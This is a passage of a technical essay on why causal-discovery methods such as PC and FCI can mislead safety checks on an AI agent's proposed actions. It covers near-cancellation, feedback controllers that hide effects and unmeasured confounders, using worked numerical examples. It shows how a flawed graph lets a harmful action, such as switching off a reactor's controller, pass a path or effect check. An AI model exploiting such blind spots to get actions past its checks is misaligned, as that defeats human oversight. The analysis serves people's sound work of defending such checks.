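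This is a strong reply to the worry about cancellation, and anyone learning a graph from an agent's logs should use the order if it is available. But if the log has one row per hour and the autoscaler reacts within seconds, the timestamps don't show the order, so somebody who knows the system has to supply it. The mechanism, M, can also follow A too closely for a test to reliably detect A's direct effect on H. If the noise in M had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, M would be almost a copy of A, and the partial correlation between A and H given M would fall to 0.03. A test on 1,000 rows would miss a correlation that small 83% of the time, even though the direct effect is still 0.5.

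### Faithfulness with a margin

A near-faithfulness violation is a real dependence so close to zero that we can't distinguish it from independence in a finite sample. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that in a finite sample we also can't distinguish a model that is close to an unfaithful one from a truly unfaithful one, so we may find the wrong graph in either case. How close to zero the dependence has to be depends on the amount of data. The cut-off of a 5% test is roughly 1.96/√n, which is 0.062 for 1,000 rows and 0.0062 for 100,000.

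Zhang and Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), therefore proposed a version of the faithfulness assumption with a margin. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair of variables and every set S of other variables that does not d-separate them, their partial correlation given S is greater than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness. The server model satisfies the condition only for λ below 0.017.

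Uhler and colleagues work out what the condition demands of three variables joined by three arrows. Write a for the coefficient on A → M, b for A → H and c for M → H. A dependence can vanish in six ways:

| Pair | Held fixed | The dependence vanishes if | Correlation in the server model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and M | nothing | a = 0 | 0.62 |
| A and H | nothing | b + ac = 0 | 0.02 |
| M and H | nothing | c + ab + a²c = 0 | −0.39 |
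| A and M | H | a − bc = 0 | 0.69 |
| A and H | M | b = 0 | 0.36 |
| M and H | A | c = 0 | −0.51 |

Three of these conditions describe an absent arrow. The other three are balances between arrows, and they can hold even when every coefficient is large. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about b + ac = 0. When a = bc, A and M look independent once H is fixed, so PC would delete the edge between the jobs and the autoscaler.

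We can picture the three coefficients as a point in a cube. Each condition in the table describes a surface through the cube, three of them flat and three curved. Surfaces have no volume, so exact violations have probability zero. λ-strong-faithfulness also excludes a layer around each surface, and these layers have volume.

### How often random models come close

To measure that volume, Uhler and colleagues assume that the coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and that all noise terms have variance 1. They then ask what share of the possible models violates λ-strong-faithfulness.

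The simplest case is a tree in which every variable except the root has exactly one parent. Only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and the only danger is a weak arrow. A coefficient falls within λ of zero with probability λ. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, and all of them avoid that range with probability (1 − λ)^(p−1). At least a share of

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

of the models therefore violates the condition. For any fixed λ, this share approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

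Graphs in which several routes connect the same variables have more ways to fail. Uhler and colleagues derive bounds of the same form, with larger exponents, for two such shapes. One is a ring, meaning that the edges form a single loop if we ignore their directions. In the other, a single source influences p − 2 mediators, which all influence one final variable. For ten variables, their formulas give these minimum shares of violating models:

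| Shape of the graph | Exponent | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ring | 46 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| One source, eight mediators, one final variable | 1,032 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 64% |

For graphs without a special shape, Uhler and colleagues simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting. Among graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the share of violating models was close to 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. The share rose with more variables or more edges.

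A 5% test has a cut-off of λ = 0.1 with about 400 rows of data, 0.01 with about 38,000 and 0.001 with about 3.8 million. Even with 3.8 million rows, about 70% of these small, sparse models contain at least one dependence that the test would miss more than half the time.

PC doesn't need all of these dependences, since it never runs most of the possible tests. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with only the pairs joined by an edge, and with no more variables held fixed than the largest number of neighbours in the graph. The share of violations fell only slightly, mostly in sparse graphs. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) also found that faithfulness violations can be very common. They drew 1,000 random linear Gaussian models with ten variables, tested for independences at the 10% level and compared the results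 with the true graphs.

A violation somewhere in the graph may be irrelevant to the action under review. The 70% is also a share of a cube of possible coefficient values, and nobody has shown that real systems are spread evenly through it. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so near-violations are more common than the simulations suggest if real coefficients cluster around zero, and rarer if most effects are strong. Engineered systems may not resemble random draws, because engineers often tune one effect to offset another, most obviously in feedback control.

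The problem isn't confined to weak effects, which matter less for safety, because strong effects can also nearly cancel. Uhler and colleagues tested what happens when every coefficient must be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. In trees, this removed a large part of the problem. The covariance between two variables joined by a path of d arrows is then at least c^d in size, where c is the minimum coefficient size, so it can't get arbitrarily close to zero on a short path. In dense graphs the restriction made little difference, because many paths connect the same pair of variables and their contributions can cancel however large they are. The server model has the same problem as the dense graphs, even though its smallest coefficient is 0.5.

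### Convergence without an error rate

PC's correctness proof implies that the algorithm is pointwise consistent, which means that for each model satisfying its assumptions, the probability that it outputs the wrong equivalence class falls to zero as the data grow. How much data it needs depends on the model, which is what we are trying to find out. Uniform consistency is a stronger guarantee because it requires the worst error probability across all allowed models to fall to zero. With a uniformly consistent method, we can choose an error rate and find a sample size that achieves it, whichever model is true.

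In the server model, the direct effect of A on H is 0.5 and the total effect is 0.02, which a test on a million rows would almost certainly detect. If the direct effect were 0.4805, the total effect would be only 0.0005, and the same test would miss it about 93% of the time. For any larger sample, we can choose a direct effect close enough to 0.48 that the test misses the total effect about as often. Enough data would reveal the total effect in any one of these models, but at every sample size the worst miss rate across them stays near 95%.

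Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved a general version of this result, which Zhang and Spirtes summarise. Given only the Markov condition and faithfulness, uniformly reliable causal inference is impossible unless the order of the variables is known and hidden confounders are ruled out.

Zhang and Spirtes illustrate the result with the graph used earlier to introduce PC, in which workload and room temperature influence chip temperature, and chip temperature influences an alarm. In a rival graph, workload and room temperature influence the alarm directly, and the alarm influences chip temperature. With suitable coefficients, the rival produces data arbitrarily close to those of the original, but cooling the chip quiets the alarm only in the original.

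The probability that a harmful action passes an effect check is at most α + P(graph wrong), but pointwise consistency doesn't give a value for P(graph wrong) at any sample size.

λ-strong-faithfulness does provide one. Zhang and Spirtes prove that under this assumption the standard tests identify the equivalence class with uniform consistency, however small λ is. We can then work out a sample size. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 tests. If each test errs with a probability of at most 0.05/11,520, all of them are right with a probability of at least 95%. For Gaussian data and λ = 0.05, this takes about 33,000 rows. For λ = 0.01 it takes about 820,000.

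A safety check could use a statement of that kind, but only if someone can justify λ on grounds other than the data, because a correlation just below λ looks like independence in the data. In Uhler and colleagues' simulations, about 90% of the sparse ten-variable models violate the assumption at λ = 0.01, and the calculation offers no protection for those models.

Zhang and Spirtes also consider a weaker assumption, the k-Constraint. It requires the partial correlation between two variables joined by an arrow to be at least k times the size of the arrow's standardised coefficient, whatever else is held fixed. This allows weak arrows, but a small correlation always means a small direct effect. In the server model, the total effect of A on H is 0.04 times the direct effect, so any k above 0.04 rules the model out.

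Zhang and Spirtes prove that under the weaker assumption, a uniformly consistent test must sometimes return "no conclusion". Their modified algorithm does this when a correlation needed to orient the arrows may be below a chosen threshold. A safety check built on such an algorithm needs a verdict for these cases, like ABSTAIN in Rovai's verifier. The guarantee no longer holds if the check treats "no conclusion" as "no effect".

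### The limits of a single test

The calculations so far assume linear equations and Gaussian noise. Without such restrictions, there is a fundamental limit on even a single test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. Shah and Peters (2018) prove this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the continuous distribution of the data, then it also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. This is true at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

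With such a test, PC would delete a true edge at least 95% of the time when it first tests that edge while holding a continuous variable fixed.

Testing whether X and Y are independent given Z is hard when Z is continuous. No two rows have exactly the same value of Z, so we can't compare cases that are alike in Z, and an apparent link between X and Y might always come from both following Z in some very irregular way. If Z takes only a few values, we can run an ordinary independence test among the rows that share each value. Testing without conditioning is also easier, because shuffling one column of the table shows what the data would look like if X and Y were independent.

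A useful test therefore has to restrict how X and Y may depend on Z. Fisher's Z test assumes a linear Gaussian model, which an autoscaler violates if it adds whole servers once the load crosses a threshold. Shah and Peters propose a more flexible alternative, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test controls the false-rejection rate if the predictions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

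This shifts the assumption to regression, where analysts have more experience because they can check how well a regression predicts. But the test detects only dependences that produce a nonzero covariance. If more jobs made the delay more erratic without changing its average, the covariance could be zero and the test could miss a real danger.

Averin and colleagues explain that most tests lose power quickly as one holds more variables fixed. Holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed, for example, splits the data into 1,024 groups, so 1,000 rows average about one per group. They also report that no tools exist to estimate the expected power for a whole graph, because the tests depend on one another and the algorithm reuses their results to orient edges.

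### How one wrong test spreads

A missed dependence can misdirect arrows as well as remove edges, because PC uses the separating sets it records to draw its arrows. Faltenbacher and colleagues give a minimal example, the chain X → Y → Z with both coefficients equal to 0.2 and unit noise. Nothing cancels here, but the effect of X on Z is only 0.04 and their correlation is about 0.039. If the test finds X and Z independent, PC concludes that Y is a collider and returns X → Y ← Z. The edge between Y and Z points the wrong way, so a path check would approve any action on Y, whatever its effect on Z.

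Faltenbacher and colleagues write that this happens in most simulations even with 10,000 rows, but that doesn't fit the 5% Fisher's Z test they describe. By its formula, the test misses the correlation only about 2.5% of the time with 10,000 rows. With 1,000 rows it misses the correlation about 76% of the time, so the example is still a serious one at that sample size.

Extra tests can expose this mistake, because X and Z are independent given Y, which can't be true if Y is a collider. Variants of PC that run this test can detect the conflict, and Faltenbacher and colleagues' coherency scores build on the same idea. In the server model, the corresponding test finds a strong dependence between A and H given M, as the wrong graph predicts, so extra tests of this kind help against weak chains but not against this form of cancellation. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy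 in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, add that resampling the data doesn't help against faithfulness violations either.

One false collider can also reverse arrows far from it. Faller and Janzing describe a chain that runs from Xₖ down to X₁, where X₁ influences both X₀ and another variable Z. Suppose every test is right except one, which misses the dependence between X₀ and Z. PC then draws X₀ → X₁ ← Z. It must orient the next edge as X₁ → X₂ to avoid creating more colliders at X₁, and the same rule reverses the rest of the chain up to Xₖ.

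One wrong test result therefore reverses k + 1 arrows. If the agent's action sets Xₖ and the protected variable is X₀, the learned graph omits the true route from Xₖ to X₀. With the correct test result, PC would have left all these edges undirected. The mistake can be common. If X₁ has variance 1 and influences both X₀ and Z with a coefficient of 0.2, a test on 1,000 rows misses the dependence between X₀ and Z about three times in four.

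Such errors are sometimes visible in the graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues show an example in which two supposed colliders require opposite directions for the edges between them. At least one test result must then be wrong or an assumption must have failed, and arrows beyond the disputed edges may also be wrong. Some implementations resolve the conflict by overwriting the earlier orientation with the later one, so people using the graph can't see that there was a conflict.

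Missed dependences can also leave false edges in the graph. Suppose the servers also handle a second group of users, whose delay K follows the same equation as H but with its own noise. H and K do not influence each other, and they are independent given A and M. But if PC has already deleted the edges A – H and A – K, A is no longer a neighbour of H or K, so PC never tests whether H and K are independent given both A and M. Given M alone, their partial correlation is 0.13, which a test on 1,000 rows detects about 99% of the time. PC therefore keeps a false edge between H and K.

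Jahn and colleagues analyse the case where effects cancel exactly and propose the m-conservative PC algorithm to avoid this failure. It first estimates an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. It then tests whether each pair is independent given every set of variables within m steps of either one in this graph, so an early deletion can't prevent a later test. Where the results conflict, it marks the directions as ambiguous. In the example above, it would test H and K given A and M and remove the false edge.

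For linear Gaussian data without hidden confounders, and under a much weaker form of faithfulness, Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected false discovery rate is at most

(Δ + 1) · α + p.

Here Δ is the largest number of neighbours in the true graph, α is the significance level, and p is the probability that the first step misses a link. With Δ = 3, α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound is 21%. It holds for finite samples, which is an advance over guarantees that hold only with unlimited data.

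But the false discovery rate counts only edges and arrowheads that imply a dependence absent from the true graph. In the three-variable server model, the true graph has all three arrows and implies no independence, so no claimed dependence can be false. The wrong graph A → M ← H therefore has a false discovery rate of zero. The new algorithm would return it too if its test missed the dependence between A and H, because only the empty set would seem to separate them and the test results would be consistent with each other. Jahn and colleagues state that they assume no control over missed dependences, the errors that lead a path check to approve a harmful action.

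## Agents and controllers that hide the effects they regulate

In the server model, the jobs had almost no overall effect on the delay because the coefficients happened to balance. A feedback controller cancels effects because that is its function. A thermostat, a cruise control or an agent that adds servers whenever delays grow measures the variable it regulates and keeps acting until the deviation is gone. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation takes a coincidence, therefore doesn't apply to these systems.

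### A controller in two equations

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a very simple case. P is the variable that the controller perceives, such as the temperature of a room, and R is the set point. O is the controller's output, such as the heat from a radiator. The disturbance D covers everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather. The model is

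- dO/dt = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

The heating (O) increases while the room is below the set point and decreases while it is above, at a rate that depends on the gap and the gain k. The temperature (P) is the sum of the effects of the heating and the weather (D). O and P influence each other directly, and D influences P. O and D have no direct link, because the controller doesn't measure the weather.

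Kennaway sets k to 100 and R to 0 and lets D vary smoothly and at random, with a standard deviation of 1. D changes over about a second, while the controller settles within about a hundredth of a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gives these correlations:

| Pair | Direct link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
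| O and D | None | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between D and O, the two variables with no direct link, because O has to cancel D almost perfectly to keep their sum constant.

With R at 0, the first equation makes P proportional to the rate of change of O. Over a long run, a bounded quantity such as O rises through each level about as often as it falls through it, so its level and its rate of change are uncorrelated. The correlation between O and P is therefore zero. This holds for any positive gain, and a longer log only brings the measured correlation closer to zero.

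The equations imply that the correlation of 0.043 between P and D is real, although Kennaway treats it as indistinguishable from zero. If O and P are uncorrelated, the correlation between P and D equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. Kennaway reports that D varies 23.2 times as much as P, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. The correlation arises because the controller is slightly imperfect, and Fisher's Z test would need about 4,200 independent readings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten times the gain, the test would need about 420,000.

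The PC algorithm returns a wrong graph even when it detects the leak. With 1,000 readings, PC usually deletes both edges at P and leaves the temperature connected to nothing. With 10,000, it usually keeps the edge between P and D. O and P are still independent with nothing held fixed, so PC makes D a collider and returns O → D ← P. According to this graph, the radiator and the room temperature influence the weather. A person would reject that at once, but a path check would find no route from O to P in either graph.

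The PC algorithm's correctness proof doesn't cover systems with loops, but the loop can't be detected from these data. *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference* (2008) showed that part of the faithfulness assumption can be tested. Kennaway replies that such tests can't help with control systems, because the data are faithful to some graph, but never the true one.

### Approving the off switch

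Suppose P is the temperature of a chemical reactor and O is the heat from a steam valve. An agent proposes to reduce wear on the valve by fixing it at its average position, which amounts to switching the controller off. In the logs, the valve's movements are uncorrelated with the temperature, so the learned graph has no path between them and the proposal passes a path check.

Fixing O at 0 reduces the second equation to P = D and raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 0.043 to 1. The temperature almost never left a band of ±0.2 before, and now it is outside that band 84% of the time.

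An effect check can also fail. A regression of temperature on valve position gives an effect of about 0, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.003 for 1,000 readings, while the true effect is 1. Adjusting for the disturbance would give the right answer, but only if the log contains nearly all of it. Kennaway also simulates a case where measured disturbances account for 90% of the variance of D. The model's equations imply that a regression on the valve and these measured disturbances would put the valve's effect at about 0.02. The valve also offsets the unmeasured 10%, and the regression can't separate the effect of those disturbances from the valve's own effect.

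### Actions that the log never contains

The effect of the reactor's valve is hidden even though the valve moves all the time. A consistent policy can also hide an effect by never trying the alternatives. Buildings heat in winter and cool in summer, so their logs don't show what heating does in summer. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) call this an input coverage problem in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*. They trained a standard neural network on a building's operating records. It fitted the training data better than two models with built-in physics, but predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on.

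Di Natale and colleagues attribute this mistake to the missing combinations. But the network could also have made it by learning that cooling runs when the building is hot, a pattern that feedback produces, so the example doesn't separate the two problems. The two problems need different remedies. Better measurements of the disturbance can uncover an effect that a controller hides, but no measurement can show the result of an action that nobody has taken. For that, Di Natale and colleagues use prior knowledge, adding a component that makes heating raise the predicted temperature. On validation data, their model was about as accurate as the unconstrained network.

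In either case, somebody is using data collected while the system ran one way to predict what will happen when it runs another way. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, treats this as a central difficulty of designing controllers from data, because a new controller is meant to change how the system behaves.

### Faster sampling, probing signals and new set points

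Taking readings faster than the controller reacts doesn't by itself restore the missing correlation. Kennaway repeats the simulation with a disturbance ten times as fast as the controller, and O and P are still uncorrelated. Faster readings help only if the analyst also models how each reading depends on earlier ones, and even then the log may be ambiguous.

For example, let T be the temperature and V the valve position at each time step, and suppose (again with invented coefficients) that

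- Tₜ₊₁ = 0.9Tₜ + 0.5Vₜ + noise
- Vₜ = −Tₜ

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Tₜ₊₁ = 0.4Tₜ + noise. A room that loses heat faster and whose valve has no effect would follow the same equation, so the two rooms would produce the same log no matter how long they were recorded. Fixing the valve at 0 would roughly double the standard deviation of the temperature in the first room and change nothing in the second. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise notes that adding a controller may make identifiable parameters impossible to identify.

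But a log recorded at a constant set point can sometimes be informative enough. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of linear systems with a known controller, provided the controller is sufficiently complex or the delay is sufficiently long compared with the system's own dynamics. If the valve in the example took two steps longer to act, the log would follow Tₜ₊₁ = 0.9Tₜ − 0.5Tₜ₋₂ + noise, and the valve's effect would appear as a separate term. Where this condition fails, the paper also proves that adding a sufficiently varied probing signal to the controller's output is enough. The signal is designed to keep the disturbance to the system's output within limits the user chooses.

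Changing the set point also works. When Kennaway lets R vary as much as D and independently of it, the correlation between O and P rises from 0.002 to 0.718. A plain regression of P on O would still give only about half the true effect, because half of the variation in O is a response to the disturbance. But R is independent of the weather and affects the temperature only through O, so dividing the covariance of R and P by the covariance of R and O gives the correct effect of 1.

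*NeurOpt* (2020) used data of this kind to train models of a building. In 12 of the 18 weeks of data, the set points varied at random between 22 and 28°C, each lasting one to two hours. The building was unoccupied throughout. Engineers would find it harder to justify such swings in an occupied building or a working reactor.

Intervening is the general remedy for a doubtful graph, but it needs extra care around a controller. Kennaway points out that anyone who tries to set the controlled variable must either overpower the controller, which puts the system in an abnormal state, or add another disturbance. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. However, if a disturbance should change a variable but doesn't, a controller is probably at work, and whatever changed to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's output. Anyone running a safety check could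 use this test before accepting a missing arrow in the graph.

### Discovery with feedback loops

Another reply is to use methods that allow loops. PC remains valid for some systems with loops, but its arrows then need a different interpretation. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, explain why using the example of a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. A higher water level raises the pressure, which increases the outflow. If someone enlarges the drain, the outflow jumps, and the level then falls until the outflow matches the inflow from the tap again. Blom and Mooij call this return perfect adaptation.

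In data from bathtubs that have settled, the independences match the graph inflow → outflow → pressure → level. This reverses the physical chain from level to outflow. An earlier study that ran PC on simulated data of this kind obtained the same graph. Holding the water at a higher level would increase the outflow, but a path check on the learned graph would find no path from level to outflow. Blom and Mooij suggest that perfect adaptation may also explain some of the reversed arrows that algorithms find in protein-signalling data, but consider those data too limited for strong conclusions.

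They also prove that an experiment can detect the problem. The experimenter changes the mechanism that drives a known variable and waits for the system to settle. If that variable's distribution hasn't changed, or if variables that the learned graph doesn't place downstream of it have changed, the system is capable of perfect adaptation.

Loops also affect how much data discovery needs. Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, prove the first lower bounds for identifying which variables share a feedback loop, or a set of overlapping loops, and which of these groups directly influence which others. Suppose that there are p variables, that a group contains at most s of them, and that at most d outside variables have arrows into any one group. In the worst case, every method then needs a number of samples of at least the order of

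s · log(ep/s) + d · log(ep/d),

where e is about 2.718. The first term is the cost of finding the groups, which remains even if no arrows run between them. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the cost grows and not how many samples to collect. With s = 3 and d = 2, going from 50 variables to 500 raises the sum by only about 60%.

The paper's algorithm, BlockExo, achieves the same growth if the effects it has to detect stay clearly above zero. In simulations with 50 variables, it recovered the groups and the arrows between them in all 20 runs, using 384 to 768 samples depending on the setting. This output could be enough for a path check, because any two variables in the same group have paths to each other. An effect check also needs the arrows and effect sizes inside each group, which the method doesn't determine.

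The results also assume linear equations, no hidden confounders and independent noise in every equation, with at most one Gaussian noise term. Kennaway's controller doesn't fit these assumptions. Its equation has no noise and, once the system settles, reduces to P = R, which doesn't contain O.

### Whether to expect such failures

Philosophers disagree about how much these cases matter. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) argues that we should expect faithfulness to fail in systems that evolved to keep something constant. The argument that such failures have probability zero assumes that coefficients are drawn evenly from a range. Andersen notes that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet we meet them all the time because we don't pick numbers at random. Sea slugs in estuaries, for example, keep their internal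 salinity steady while the water's salinity varies widely. Slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms died, so the survivors are disproportionately those whose internal salinity is independent of the water's.

Andersen adds that a data set can violate faithfulness even if the system doesn't. If a process returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds, an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss the response. The right intervention would reveal the response, but choosing that intervention usually requires the graph the investigator is trying to find.

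*When Dependence Disappears* proposes a way for dependence to be hidden without regulation. In its toy example, predators have opposite effects on prey growth in two phases of an ecological cycle, so predators and prey growth look almost unrelated when the data cover both phases equally. The article holds that this takes no fine-tuning, but the phases do have to be close to balanced. If the correlation is 0.6 in one phase and −0.6 in the other, a 55:45 split already leaves an overall correlation of about 0.06, roughly the cut-off for detecting a correlation in 1,000 rows.

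Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that regulated systems violate faithfulness everywhere but denies that this undermines causal inference. His main example is the Watt governor, a device that reduces the steam supply when an engine speeds up. A brief change in the engine's load affects its speed only momentarily. In Weinberger's view, the change is not a cause of the long-run speed, so a long-run model is right to omit the arrow from load to speed. He thinks problems arise only when someone applies a model to the wrong time scale.

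This defence works for actions that leave the controller running. If an agent proposes to open a window in a room with a good thermostat, a graph without an arrow from the weather to the temperature correctly predicts no lasting change. But if the agent disconnects the thermostat, the room will settle into a different equilibrium, which a graph learned while the thermostat was on doesn't describe at any time scale.

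## Variables that were never measured

While a controller hides a real effect by cancelling it, an unmeasured confounder can make a harmful action look beneficial, even when every row of the log is accurate and every statistical test gives the right answer.

Suppose that an agent manages the processors in a data centre. T is their clock speed. The protected variable Y is the safety margin, meaning how far the chips stay below the temperature at which they shut down. U is the coldness of the cooling air. The operators have tended to run the processors faster when the air was cold. Measure everything as a deviation from its average, and let

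- U = e₁
- T = U + e₂
- Y = −T + 3U + e₃

where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. (The coefficients are again invented.) Nobody recorded the air temperature, so the log contains only T and Y.

Each extra unit of clock speed (T) reduces the margin (Y) by 1. But in the log, high speeds tend to occur in cold air, which widens the margin. T has a variance of 2, and its covariance with Y is −2 + 3 = 1, so a regression of Y on T gives an effect of 1/2 = +0.5. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.052 and the one-sided 95% lower bound is about +0.41. With 100,000 rows, the bound is +0.49. An effect check that requires the bound to be at least 0 approves a higher clock speed in both cases.

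As in the petrol market example, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The petrol data included income, so a better graph would have fixed that estimate, but here the missing variable was never measured.

To see where the error comes from, write α for the true effect of T on Y, δ for the effect of U on Y, and γ for the effect of U on T, and let U have variance 1. Then Y = αT + δU + e₃, and the regression gives

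Cov(T, Y) / Var(T) = α + δγ / Var(T).

Chernozhukov and colleagues call the second term the omitted confounder bias. In the example it is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which turns −1 into +0.5. The bias disappears only if U has no effect on T or no effect on Y.

If cold air widened the margin by 2 per unit instead of 3, the bias would be exactly 1 and the regression would give 0. PC would then delete the edge between clock speed and margin, and a path check would approve the action too.

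The reversal can also happen when relationships aren't linear. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who won't recover under either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. With the example's free parameter set to 0.1, the recorded recovery rate is 0% under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients, while giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 30%. An agent that can't see patients' ages would choose treatment 1, the worse treatment.

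### Three models, one data set

We might hope that the data contain some trace of the hidden variable. With two Gaussian variables they contain none. Each of these models gives T a variance of 2, Y a variance of 6 and the pair a covariance of 1:

| Model | Equation for Y | Effect of T on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only | Y = 0.5T + noise of variance 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Confounder only | Y = U + noise of variance 5 | 0 |
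| Effect and confounder | Y = −T + 3U + noise of variance 1 | −1 |

Those three numbers fix the whole joint distribution of two centred Gaussian variables, so no test can separate the models. Chernozhukov and colleagues make this point about the first two models. If we may choose the confounder freely, we can build a matching model for any effect size, positive or negative. The data are also consistent with there being no confounder. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute the assumption that the omitted variable bias is zero.

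### What FCI concludes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is the best-known method that drops PC's assumption of causal sufficiency. It still assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and works in four steps.

1. Connect every pair of variables with an edge that has a circle at each end. A circle means "not yet known".
2. Delete edges and record the separating sets as PC does. With hidden variables around, the neighbours of a pair may not be enough to separate it, so FCI also tries sets that include more distant variables.
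3. Find the colliders in the same way as PC, and replace the circles that point into them with arrowheads.
4. Apply a list of orientation rules until none of them changes anything.

The original version had five rules, which find every arrowhead that the independences determine but not every tail (the plain end of an arrow). *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) added rules that find the remaining tails. If every independence test is correct, the output is now as informative as the independences allow.

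That output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. It stands for a whole class of causal models, some with hidden variables and some without. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles, Latent Variables* (2018) gives the exact meaning of the marks. An arrowhead at B, on an edge between A and B, means that B is not a cause of A. A tail at A means that A is a cause of B, possibly through other variables. A circle means that some models in the class have an arrowhead there and others a tail. If no selection bias governs which rows enter the data, the edges read as follows:

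| Edge | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some set of measured variables makes A and B independent | Whether A influences B through other measured variables |
| A → B | A causes B, directly or indirectly | Whether a hidden confounder also links them; the size and sign of the effect |
| A ↔ B | A hidden confounder links them, and neither causes the other | What the confounder is |
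| A o→ B | B does not cause A | Whether A causes B, a hidden confounder links them, or both |
| A o–o B | No set of measured variables separates them | Whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither |

On the data-centre log, FCI has only one test to run. The correlation between T and Y is 0.29, which is easy to detect with 1,000 rows, so the edge stays. There is no third variable to form a collider, so no orientation rule applies and the result is T o–o Y. If the operators know that the margin doesn't influence the clock speed, they can change the edge to T o→ Y. All three models in the table above are still possible.

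The edge T o→ Y is the correct answer, and it would have prevented the false pass. A path check must treat this edge as a possible route from T to Y. An effect check has no valid estimate, so it should return something like the ABSTAIN or EXPERIMENT outputs of Rovai's verifier.

### What two more columns can reveal

Extra variables help even if none of them measures U. Suppose the log also records the backlog of jobs W₁ and the price of electricity W₂, and that both influence the clock speed. Split the noise in T into 0.6W₁ + 0.6W₂ plus a remainder of variance 0.28, where W₁ and W₂ are independent of each other and of everything else, with variance 1. T still has a variance of 2, and the three models still agree about T and Y. They now disagree about W₁ and Y:

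| Model | Correlation of W₁ and Y | The same with T held fixed | FCI's edge between T and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect only | 0.12 | 0 | T → Y |
| Confounder only | 0 | −0.14 | T ←o Y |
| Effect and confounder | −0.24 | −0.42 | T o–o Y |

The middle column of numbers is the informative one. If air temperature (U) influences both clock speed (T) and the margin (Y), then clock speed is a collider between the backlog and air temperature. Among periods with the same clock speed, a long backlog suggests that the air was warmer, and warmer air means a smaller margin. Without the confounder, the backlog is unrelated to the margin among periods with the same clock speed.

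The first row is a Y structure: two unconnected variables point into T, and T points to Y. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) explain in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* that in every model with the same independences, T causes Y and there is no confounder between them, hidden or measured. Three variables aren't enough to establish this. The pattern W₁ → T ← W₂ shows only that T causes neither W₁ nor W₂, since hidden confounders could produce both arrows.

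An arrow like this one is called visible. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) defines T → Y as visible if some variable that shares no edge with Y has an edge into T, or if a longer path plays a similar role. A visible arrow rules out a hidden confounder between its two ends.

In the second row, the arrowhead at T shows that the clock speed does not cause the margin. Replacing the electricity price with a variable that influences only the margin, such as fan wear, would let FCI add the second arrowhead and return T ↔ Y, which reveals the confounder directly.

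The third row is the dangerous case, and FCI can't tell whether it involves a hidden confounder. The backlog and the price both stay connected to the margin whatever we hold fixed, but direct effects of backlog and price on the margin would also explain that. Someone who knows the machines can tell which explanation is right. If the backlog affects the margin only through the clock speed, it is an instrumental variable, like the varying set point in Kennaway's simulation. Dividing its covariance with Y by its covariance with T then gives −0.6/0.6 = −1, the true effect.

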